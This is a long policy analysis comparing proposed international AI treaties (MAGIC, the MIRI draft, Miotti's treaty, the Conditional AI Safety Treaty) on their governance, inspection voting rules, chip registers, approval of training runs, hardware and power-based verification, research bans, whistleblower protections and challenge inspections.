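MAGIC would have a monopoly on advanced AI, so it needs at least as much oversight as the states that give up their own projects. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, don't name a governing body or a voting rule. Member states would order cloud companies to block large training runs and would verify one another's compliance. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, promise "democratic oversight" of the same laboratory and expect world leaders and AI experts to determine when innovation is safe, but they don't specify which leaders or what happens if the experts disagree.

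The laboratory would have a stake in several of those decisions. Hausenloy and colleagues want the compute threshold to fall as algorithms improve. Each reduction would bring more research under MAGIC's monopoly, and MAGIC's scientists would be the obvious people to advise on it. The laboratory would start with narrow scientific systems and move on to general-purpose ones if the earlier work proved safe. Its staff would know the most about whether that work was safe, but they would also want to continue it.

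Outsiders would find it hard to check the international laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose. Its researchers would work in separate compartments under secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences, and the laboratory would vet its research before sharing it, even with member countries. Most members would observe the moratorium without taking part in the most advanced research. The secrecy has a good purpose, since a stolen model could be as dangerous as one built in breach of the moratorium. But a government that had given up its own programme would have to trust the laboratory's account of what it had built.

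Hausenloy and colleagues offer members a share of the benefits in return. The first benefits would be scientific results such as new medicines, which members could share at little cost. Later systems might automate a large fraction of economic work, and dividing the profits would be far more contentious. The plan calls for equitable distribution but has no formula. This is also an enforcement problem, because a country that expected a poor share would have a motive to start its own project.

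Miotti's treaty would have a single future agency verify compliance, research powerful AI systems and adjust the thresholds. The agency could also lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely, so it would be judging its own work. Assigning research and inspection to separate bodies, and letting neither lift the moratorium, would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

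As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, Bilge's blueprint would allow only a joint laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP and would bar everyone, including the laboratory, from going above 2.5 × 10^25. The upper limit would help because an inspector could check it without having to judge whether the laboratory's methods are safe.

### National institutes with the power to pause

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give existing AI safety institutes, rather than a new body, the power to pause development. In early 2025 Scholefield and colleagues listed institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China is not on their list and would have to name an auditor that the others trusted.

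Most of the institutes would also need new legal powers. The British and American ones began as testing bodies that depended on developers' cooperation and had no authority to stop a training run. Their governments renamed them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, but did not give them that authority. The EU's AI Office is closer to a regulator. Through it, the European Commission can use the AI Act to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and impose fines, with these powers enforceable from August 2026. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. But this power covers only the market, so a developer could still complete a dangerous training run elsewhere and never offer the model in Europe.

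The treaty would also have to settle who in the network decides whether to pause development. If each institute supervised its own country's developers, the American institute would decide whether to pause an American company, perhaps under pressure from a government that wanted the model. If the institutes voted, foreign officials could halt a company's work against its government's wishes. Scholefield and colleagues' phrase, a network "with authority to pause development", fits either arrangement, but governments would see the two as very different treaties.

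Barten's essay *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* argues that the institutes are best placed to judge how close to losing control is too close. It suggests that developers might have to show a yearly risk of losing control below, say, 0.002% (one in 50,000), the standard it gives for nuclear reactors. If accidents were independent, showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 150,000 years of operation without an accident (roughly 3/*p* years for a yearly risk *p*). Reactor engineers avoid this by calculating how known components fail, but nobody can yet do the same for a large AI model. The British institute has stated that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

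The institutes could still do useful work with a less exact standard. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot perform a dangerous task in testing is probably safe in that respect, while one that can may or may not be dangerous in practice. Tests could then clear many models and leave the institutes to argue over the rest. The outcome in those cases would depend on who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply evidence of safety, which would let an institute pause a run if it was unsure whether the run was safe. If the institute had to prove danger first, it would often act too late or not at all.

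### When the suspect has a vote

Under the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection in China needs China's vote, because Article III has no exception for a member whose own territory is in question. If American intelligence found signs of an undeclared data centre in western China, China could block the inspection. If evidence came from another source, China could also stop the Council from ruling that it had broken the agreement. The United States has the same protection, but no other country does, so the United States and China could together order an inspection in France over French objections.

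If a Council member is willing to use its veto, the Council's own procedure cannot end in a ruling. This amounts to setting *q* to zero in the deterrence condition given earlier, and no penalty is large enough to make up for that. Deterrence between the two strongest AI powers would then depend on what each could discover and do alone.

Two existing treaties have different voting rules for inspections. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve an on-site inspection. The table compares these rules with the two MIRI versions.

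| | Council members | An inspection goes ahead if | Smallest group that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI draft, November 2025** | 2 | both approve | 1, which may be the suspect |
| **ISIA, September 2025** | 15 | a majority approves | 8 by voting, or 6 by staying away |
| **Nuclear test-ban treaty** | 51 | 30 approve | 22 |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | 41 | fewer than 31 vote to stop it | 31, without the accuser or suspect |

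Abstentions also have opposite effects under the rules in the last two rows. If a small country abstains to avoid taking sides against a suspect it trades with heavily, its abstention counts against the inspection under the test-ban treaty but in favour of it under the chemical weapons rule. MIRI cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model for challenge inspections, but the November draft does not adopt this rule.

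Scher and colleagues defend the Council as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities". No agreement can work without the United States and China, and powerful states will join only if it serves their security and economic interests. Scher and colleagues also want a group of decision-makers small enough to change the rules quickly. Finally, both countries would continue to use their own intelligence services to verify compliance, so each would get the assurance it needs while giving up as little autonomy as possible.

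The first reason is plausible, but the Chemical Weapons Convention is evidence against it. The United States and China both joined it without a veto over challenge inspections. However, no member has ever requested such an inspection, so neither country has had to accept one. The American law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Neither country has ratified the test-ban treaty, which has never entered into force. Frontier AI is also worth far more to both governments than chemical weapons were. They might accept the chemical weapons rule and still refuse to let inspectors in, but an open refusal would at least breach the treaty, whereas a veto under the MIRI draft is lawful.

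The argument about speed works only while the Council is tiny. If each member independently had a 90% chance of supporting a decision, a Council of two would support it unanimously 81% of the time, a Council of five 59% of the time and a Council of fifteen only 21% of the time. A majority of fifteen would almost always approve it. Scher and colleagues want to be able to add states to the Council, but under consensus each new member would have a veto.

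Independent verification is the strongest of the three reasons. A Chinese veto would not stop the United States from detecting violations by satellite or through sources inside Chinese laboratories. It would, however, keep inspectors out of the building, where they might learn whether the chips were training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Scher and colleagues cite the American-Soviet missile treaties as precedents for leaving verification to the parties, but those treaties gave each side a right to inspect. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to eighteen inspections a year at declared sites without a council vote.

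A refusal would be evidence of a violation, though perhaps weak. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that the site is illegal, and that a guilty government would always refuse an inspection. If innocent governments refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the estimate to 71%. If they refuse 80% of the time to protect military or commercial secrets, it rises only to 24%. The veto would therefore do less damage if both countries routinely allowed inspections, but the draft gives them no reason to start doing so.

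If a council of two excluded the suspect from the vote, the accuser would decide alone, and either government could demand entry to the other's most secret sites whenever it liked. Drafters who want to keep the Council small could give each side a yearly quota of challenge inspections that the other may not veto. This would limit harassment and still leave a government that cheated unsure which site the other would choose. Or they could add enough other states to decide the matter without the accuser or the accused, as the chemical weapons rule does. Washington and Beijing are probably more likely to accept the quota, but it offers nothing to the other members, who would still depend on those two governments to ask for an inspection.

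## Declaring chips and checking training runs

Treaty officials would rarely carry out challenge inspections and would mostly check what members had declared, such as where their chips are, what the chips are used for and which training runs developers want to start. The MIRI draft describes these routine checks in detail, while the other plans leave much of this to national regulators or later negotiations.

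### The chip register

Article V of the MIRI draft gives each member 120 days to move covered chip clusters (those above 16 H100-equivalents) into monitored facilities and submit a register of them to the CTB. The register must list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them, and the member must update it at least every 90 days. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

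A member must give 14 days' notice before transferring registered chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the CTB's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the CTB has certified their destruction. Otherwise, a government could write off working chips as scrap and install them somewhere else.

Because the register is updated only every ninety days, about 130 H100s that left a data centre the day after one update could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP before the next (by the earlier formula, N = C / (rT)). The register is therefore mainly useful as a baseline for inspectors, who can compare its serial numbers with those on the chips they inspect.

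The first register would be the hardest to check because nobody has a full list of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and the remainder to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments could trace more, since they can demand sales records from chip distributors, but a member could still easily leave a few thousand chips off its register without being caught.

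Scher and colleagues also considered a staged deadline. Members would declare data centres with more than 100,000 chips within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 within the next 30, and smaller ones later. Inspectors could then start with the sites that matter most, but a member that wanted to cheat would have longer to break up a large cluster and hide the pieces.

New chips are easier to track. Article VI requires monitoring from the factory until the chips are installed in a declared facility, and production must stop at any plant the CTB cannot monitor. This is feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. The main exception is China's emerging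 supply chain, where Beijing would have to admit monitors to factories it built partly to escape foreign control.

The draft treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips. Members can expect approval to sell each other chips, but selling manufacturing equipment requires the consent of the whole Executive Council. Chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a country that acquired a factory and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer.

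### Approving a training run

Suppose a Korean company wants to train a translation model with 10^23 FLOP, which is between the Monitored Threshold and the Strict Threshold. Under Article IV, the Korean government must report the run to the CTB before it starts. The report includes all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. CTB staff examine the data under supervision, and a log records who opened what. If the staff don't get enough access, the CTB can refuse the run.

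The American and Chinese inspectors then check the code at the data centre against the AI Technique Whitelist, the CTB's list of permitted techniques. Either inspector can demand changes, and both must approve the run in writing. Engineers often adjust a run while it is under way, so the CTB approves a set of small modifications in advance and the company reports each one it makes.

During the run, the CTB can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. Afterwards, it can ask for the finished model. If a checkpoint shows worrying capabilities, the CTB can order a pause, but it would have to act quickly. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 28 hours on 1,000 H100s, so an order that took two days to agree would come after the run had finished.

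The rules on checkpoints also conflict with the draft's protections for trade secrets. Inspectors may not take data out of the building, but the CTB can demand the model itself and must share what it receives with the US and Chinese governments.

One solution is to test the model without releasing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "trusted clusters", small sets of computers that both sides secure. The inspectors supply and guard the machines, so they can trust the results. The host controls everything that leaves the room, so it can limit the output to a few words, such as whether the model passed a test. Nobody has yet built such a cluster for this purpose on the scale a treaty would need.

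Article VII requires members to accept continuous checks on what their declared chips are doing. These checks may involve inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If the CTB cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. At sites that matter to national security, the CTB may use less intrusive methods, with fewer foreign visitors. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably refuse to join without this concession, but a government planning to cheat would put its chips at one of these sites.

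### Who sees the evidence under the other plans

The plans differ in who owes the duty to report, and in whether anyone from another country can check the report.

| Plan | Who must report or apply | What officials check | Does a foreigner see the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI draft** | States, which must control their companies | Chips, code, data and models | Yes: CTB staff and American and Chinese inspectors |
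| ***A Narrow Path*, Phase 0** | Companies, to a national regulator | Licence applications | Only if the regulator shares it |
| **Conditional AI Safety Treaty** | Companies, to AI safety institutes | Models, information security and governance | Depends on which institute audits which company |
| **MAGIC** | States, acting through cloud companies | The size of training runs | In principle, since members verify one another |
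| **Miotti's treaty** | States for chips, developers for safeguards | Amount and location of chips; safety measures | Chip reports go to an unnamed international authority |

The comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten covers a plan by Miotti and others that appears to be *A Narrow Path*. The plan includes licences for developers, approval before training, a registry of chip locations and a duty on cloud companies to identify their customers. A regulator with these powers would know a great deal about its own country's developers. But other governments would have to trust what it reported, and it might be lenient with a company its own government wanted to win.

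Scholefield and colleagues propose audits that would examine how a developer protects its models from theft, how it makes decisions, and what its models can do. These audits are broader than anything in the MIRI draft and would catch a careless company that had stayed within every limit. But the results of model tests can change significantly with the wording of a question. Auditors can also examine only what they know about, so the treaty would still need a way to find developers who crossed its compute threshold without telling anyone.

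Audits can also vary in depth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a framework with four levels of assurance. The highest includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed that level called it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". An ordinary audit, which relies largely on the company's cooperation, would probably satisfy a domestic regulator but not a rival government.

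Under MAGIC, inspectors would need to know only how large a training run is. Cloud companies would block runs above the cap, and they can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long. But a state that owns its data centres doesn't need to rent, so a cap enforced this way would not cover the actor the other members would worry about most.

Article V of Miotti's treaty recognises that others must be able to verify what states report about their chips, but leaves the method to later talks. Unusually, the treaty also requires each state to develop a plan for halting a dangerous training run, before or immediately after it crosses the limit, and to test the plan regularly. No clause requires the state to let outsiders watch these tests, which could show whether a ministry knows whom to call and whether a data centre can stop a run within an hour.

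### What inspectors can verify with today's chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour. An inspector can count chips, read their serial numbers and confirm that a machine is off. It is much harder to tell what a running chip is doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or run an existing one for the public.

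According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors at a known data centre must confirm that the declared work took place, that it was legal, and that the chips did nothing else.

For the first check, inspectors could rerun parts of the training. The developer keeps a record of the run, and the inspectors repeat randomly chosen segments on computers they trust to see whether they get roughly the same results. If a share *f* of the segments is false and inspectors repeat *k* of them, the probability that they pick at least one false segment is

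1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5% of the segments are false, repeating 59 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that a false segment always looks false when repeated. But a developer might pass this check with fabricated records of a run that never happened, and researchers have not found a complete defence.

An accurate record of one run also doesn't show what the other chips were doing. Inspectors could attach power meters, work out how much energy the declared work should have used, and look for a surplus. But if the estimate can be off by 1% at a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the error could hide the energy use of 100 chips, which could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in 28 hours and one of 10^24 in under four months. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same percentage error could hide 1,000 chips, which could finish the larger run in 12 days.

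Baker and colleagues designed their methods for rules on thousands of chips running for months, and they accept that a small fraction of the work may go unobserved. The MIRI thresholds are far below that scale. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared facilities. They argue that a falling compute limit does not by itself weaken the checks there, because inspectors monitor each chip and can shut the whole building down as a last resort. Their argument holds once the power is off, but while the chips are running, the same measurement error hides a larger share of whatever the treaty forbids each time the limit falls.

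Another approach is to look for signs of training in a data centre's power use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as its speed drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that an operator had declared as ordinary use of a model, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The method needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

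They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, hiding the rhythm also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

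These are the most encouraging technical results so far, because a simple meter outside the chips could make cheating at a declared site both risky and expensive. But they come from simulated data centres, and a real operator would have years to invent a ninth method. If inspectors ran the day-long test on a thousand honest clusters, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also produce about one false accusation a day. And the meter distinguishes training from other work, but it doesn't reveal which model the operator is training or whether the CTB approved it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses the separate question of how much computation an operator could do with the measured power. It derives an upper limit but says that how tight such limits can be is an open question.

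Network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips, would reveal more. Inspectors could compare the traffic with what the declared work should have produced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway of this kind that both sides could trust, but the design is still schematic. Weaker taps could be added to existing hardware, but to capture all the traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment that connects the chips.

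The most precise evidence would come from the chips. A chip that runs only approved system software could sign a record of each job, or stop working without a current licence. According to the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, a 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues includes such licences, cryptographic proof of training, and limits on the speed of connections between chips. Several manufacturers already sell chips with related security features, and the British institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially.

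Current versions of these chip features would not withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in its own and AMD's versions in 2024, and that manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. If a flaw meant replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, it would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues favour an estimate of two to five years to develop chips secure enough against a state that fears being caught. By November 2025, they had seen little progress towards this.

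A treaty signed soon would depend on inspectors inside data centers. They could also use the cruder method of removing the fast cables between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training requires far more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so chips on slow connections can still run models for the public but are of little use for training. Inspectors can check the cables by eye. The method would fail if researchers learned to train large models over slow connections, which is one reason the MIRI draft bans research on that subject.

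### Better algorithms and the ban on research

If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a treaty has to keep lowering its FLOP limits, and each reduction increases the number of people who could break them. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable even if it were possible. A different approach to AI, such as one modelled more closely on the brain, might need so little compute that the thresholds would never apply to it.

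In response, Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research on methods that would make general AI systems much more capable or cheaper to train, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. The CTB divides this work into controlled research, which members monitor, and banned research, which they must prevent. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal. Each country sets up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials may interview people who used to work on restricted topics, and the CTB may track where those people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

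Chip declarations would not catch small-scale research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers produced around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. A cluster of eight is half the size that must be registered, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the compute that requires approval. A researcher could therefore violate the ban while complying with every rule on hardware.

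Researchers often need large experiments, which are easier to detect than small ones. Many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale, and some of the most important innovations have had different effects on large models than on small ones. A secret group limited to small experiments might therefore collect promising ideas for years without knowing which ones work at scale. This provides some protection, but a government about to leave the treaty could test them all at once as soon as it took back control of its chips.

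Much of the monitoring would have to rely on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred of them are critical. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's. If each of those contributors had an independent 1% chance of revealing a secret project in an interview, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would do so. For a team of 20, the chance would be 18%. Loyal colleagues who rehearse the same story are not independent, so the real figures could be much lower.

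Inspections would work best on organisations that inspectors already know about. Most of the 28 mechanisms that Scher lists apply to declared organisations or declared chips. A company could register its research plans in advance, keep records for inspectors and have staff from several divisions sign statements that nobody is doing banned work. An AI system could read all the company's code and report only suspicious findings, which would protect trade secrets better than human readers would. But inspectors would need to know that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. If a new model from a declared training run is better than its compute and approved techniques can explain, someone has probably made a forbidden discovery.

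The ban could be useful even if inspectors missed many violations. Scher expects that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of the earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given capability would take ten years to fall threefold with 10% of the effort remaining, or a hundred years with 1%. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the people who carried on might be among the most capable, and a government could concentrate them in one secret laboratory.

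The ban would also be harder to defend in court than a limit on chips. The United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. The government dropped its best-known case, against the magazine *The Progressive*, in 1979. AI research is far more widely known than bomb design was then, and millions of people have some training in it.

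AI systems that do research could make a ban that relies on interviews obsolete. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could advance the field much just by running, so their draft lets people keep using them. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to check what declared chips were working on, not just confirm that they weren't training models. Governments would face fewer legal objections to monitoring software than to monitoring scientists, but software is far easier to copy and hide.

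Baker and colleagues draw a different conclusion from algorithmic progress. They doubt that any treaty can keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely, and would use verification to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will later become cheap. Rules on chip manufacturing and expensive experiments could buy extra time. Their approach is easier to enforce because it does not restrict small-scale research, but it does not address the danger that worries the MIRI drafters, who think nobody could defend against a superintelligence once it existed.

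### Evaluators inside the companies

The auditors in Article IX of the MIRI draft have a precedent in the full-time inspectors that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every commercial nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector who is there every day learns what normal work looks like and notices when a team moves to another building or stops talking at lunch.

Some AI companies have promised to accept outside checks voluntarily. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. Companies rather than governments made these promises, and a company can withdraw its own.

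How useful evaluators are for enforcement depends on what they may see. With access only to a finished model, they could test its capabilities but could not tell how much compute went into it or whether a larger one was already in training. To do the work of an auditor under MIRI's draft treaty, they would need the training code, the experiment records, each cluster's schedule and permission to report problems outside the company. If companies agreed to this, a later treaty could adopt a tested system and use people who already knew how to run it. The US and Chinese governments would still be unlikely to rely on evaluators chosen by each other's companies, so each would want to send its own.

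## Inspecting a suspected site

An evaluator inside an AI company can watch only the sites the company discloses. A government planning to break a training limit would probably build elsewhere, so the other members would need a way to inspect a site they suspect. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, any member can request a challenge inspection, the Executive Council decides whether to approve it, and the accused government must open the site within 24 hours.

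### Finding the site

Scher and colleagues rate how much each detection method would help foreign governments find clusters of different sizes. The table gives their ratings for four methods and the time each cluster would take to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Inspections | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
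| **100,000** | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| **10,000** | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| **1,000** | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| **100** | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| **16** | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

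Large data centres are easy to spot because they need cooling equipment, substations and transmission lines. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI used only permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could find many more. To find sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, governments would depend mainly on sales records, smuggling investigations and people willing to talk.

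A government might also hide a large site from satellites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 H100s could train a model on the seabed, but only under demanding conditions. Large training runs need frequent manual repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater, and hydrophones could pick up the noise. A disused mine looks like a better hiding place because technicians could reach the chips, the builders could pass off their digging as mining, and a private power supply would remove the need for transmission lines.

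Article X leaves most of the searching to members' own intelligence services. Members may use national technical means, which the draft defines to include satellites, signals interception and cyber operations, and may not interfere with those of other members. The non-interference wording comes from the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. The draft does not require any member to spy, but Scher and colleagues expect governments to do so anyway for their own security. That is a safe assumption about the United States and China, but a country with few satellites would know only what others chose to share.

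The duty not to interfere is also harder to apply to computers than to missiles. Cold War satellites could photograph silos and radars in the open, but the computers in a data centre are indoors. If a foreign agency is monitoring a company's servers through a security flaw and the company fixes it, the company has arguably interfered with verification, even though the fix may also keep thieves from stealing the model. A final text would need an exception for ordinary computer security, which a cheating government would then exploit.

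### People who report a violation

Whistleblowers are the only source in the table that stays very useful at every size. The September 2025 version of the clause, *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report concealed chips, undeclared data centres or false declarations in good faith. The November draft likewise forbids retaliation and provides for asylum. Scher and colleagues added these protections because the nuclear inspection system has none, so an informant there depends on the laws of the government they are informing on.

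Asylum for people with secret knowledge has precedents. A 1949 US law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred people a year, plus their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists. Informants can matter a great deal. An Iranian exile group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, which led to sanctions and eventually to the 2015 nuclear deal, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

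*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that governments could set up whistleblower programmes within a year. Staff at a secret project could still struggle to get a message out. Baker and colleagues point out that a government could film them, tamper with their computers, and block or alter their messages, and that ordinary encryption does not protect someone whose screen is under surveillance. They suggest that inspectors meet every employee for the same length of time, so that an informant does not stand out. This would work at a declared company but not at a site unknown to inspectors, because they could not call in its staff.

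The MIRI draft also has a serious flaw for whistleblowers, because the CTB withholds nothing from the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer told the CTB about a secret data centre in China, the Chinese government would learn of the report. Anonymity might not protect the engineer if only a dozen people knew about the site. The engineer would be safer going to the American embassy, but Chinese prosecutors would almost certainly call that espionage, and a clause against retaliation is unlikely to deter a government already hiding a data centre. Letting the CTB withhold a whistleblower's report from the accused government could fix part of this problem.

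A treaty could also include payments for informants. Baker and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which reported about $600 million in awards for 2023, with each informant receiving 10% to 30% of the resulting fine. Scher and colleagues leave payment out because governments might see it as bribing their citizens to defect. That worry seems fair for a treaty that needs China's signature, but informants who have to flee with their families will need money as well as visas.

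### From the request to the gate

An inspection requested by a member can go ahead only if the Executive Council approves it, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision. The Council works by consensus, so the United States and China can each block the inspection. Even if neither did, they would have more warning than anyone else. When the suspected site is in China, Chinese officials learn of the request as soon as the Council discusses it, and the 24 hours start only after the Council has called for the inspection.

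Scher has since suggested international search warrants. An international judge, appointed beforehand with the host country's consent, could approve them. The judge could hear the evidence without alerting the suspect, and a warrant could cover files and computers as well as buildings. The host country could not veto a particular search, but it could delay the judge's appointment.

How much a violator could remove in 24 hours depends on the size of the site. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so two people with a van could take two servers, or sixteen chips, in a morning. Servers holding ten thousand chips would weigh about 160 tonnes, which nobody could remove unnoticed in a day. To make removal harder, the draft lets officials who are waiting for access watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

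The trained model is much easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Someone could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive or send it over a 10-gigabit connection in 27 minutes. Officials at the gate might find the drive but could not see a transfer by cable. The draft would be stronger if it required the site to disconnect from outside networks as soon as the Council called for an inspection. Even then, a site with about 11,600 H100s could start and finish a run of 10^24 FLOP while the inspectors were on their way.

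Inspectors would not need to find the model to prove a breach, because the MIRI draft prohibits any undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, whatever its owner has used it for. This rule is one of the draft's best features. Scher and colleagues remark that a large data centre is obvious from the inside. The one-day delay does more harm when members suspect a declared site, because the chips are allowed to be there and the operator has time to delete records and start a permitted job.

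### Who inspects, and how often

Both the government that requested the inspection and the one being inspected must approve the inspectors. The CTB keeps lists of approved people so that the two sides don't have to argue about names during the 24 hours. A government violating the treaty could therefore obstruct inspections in advance by rejecting the best chip specialists or approving very few people. Suppose a team needs six inspectors and each approved person has a 50% chance of being available at a day's notice. With 20 names on the list, a full team is available 98% of the time, but with ten names only 38%. A minimum list length would prevent this. The Chemical Weapons Convention has another useful rule, which gives a state 30 days after receiving an inspector's name to reject it, so the state cannot wait until it knows an inspection is coming.

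Past practice suggests that Washington and Beijing would rather send their own inspectors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 verification mechanisms and finds that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral ones. International bodies were disproportionately involved where the parties were adversaries, which the Uppsala researchers take as a sign that an institution's credibility matters. An approved list of inspectors is a compromise between national and international inspection, but it gives the suspected party a say in who inspects it, which it would not have if the other side chose its own inspectors.

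The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one member's territory. How much this matters depends on the quality of the intelligence behind them. If each inspection has an independent chance *s* of finding a hidden site, the chance that 20 inspections find at least one is 64% when *s* is 5%, but only 18% when *s* is 1%. Doubling the quota to 40 would raise the 18% to only 33%, so better intelligence would help more than extra inspections. In the deterrence example earlier, a state was willing to cheat if it expected to escape detection more than half the time, so even 40 inspections would not deter it when *s* is 1%.

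A cheat could lower *s* deliberately by putting large cooling plants on ordinary warehouses. It could also wait until the other members had used all 20 inspections. If they had done so by September, it could operate until January without fear of another, since raising the limit takes a consensus of the Council. Members could hold a few inspections back each year, but they might then ignore a promising lead in spring. The quota is also hard to reconcile with another of Scher and colleagues' suggestions, to send inspectors to every aluminium smelter in case somebody has turned one into a data centre, because China alone has far more than 20 smelters. The treaty text should state whether such visits count towards the quota, and it would be sensible not to count any inspection that uncovers a violation.

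### Undeclared sites in the other plans

The other plans have much less on how anyone would enter a hidden site. Under Miotti's treaty, the procedure by which states report their own chips must allow for "the detection of any undeclared or secret facilities", but a report cannot reveal a facility that the state leaves out of it. Outsiders would have no right to visit until the members had negotiated the promised protocol on independent evaluators.

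Miotti's clause on whistleblowers is firmer but narrow. Each state must establish "appropriate protections" for people who report to the state or to a trusted international entity. But the treaty defines whistleblowers only as people who report to such an entity or to the government of the country where the violation takes place, so an engineer who told a foreign government would not qualify. The treaty also doesn't mention asylum.

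Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which six include challenge inspections and five protect whistleblowers. They find that one plan, apparently *A Narrow Path*, has neither. It does have on-site inspectors, satellite and aerial surveillance, and power monitoring, so its members might well find a secret data centre but have no agreed way to enter it.

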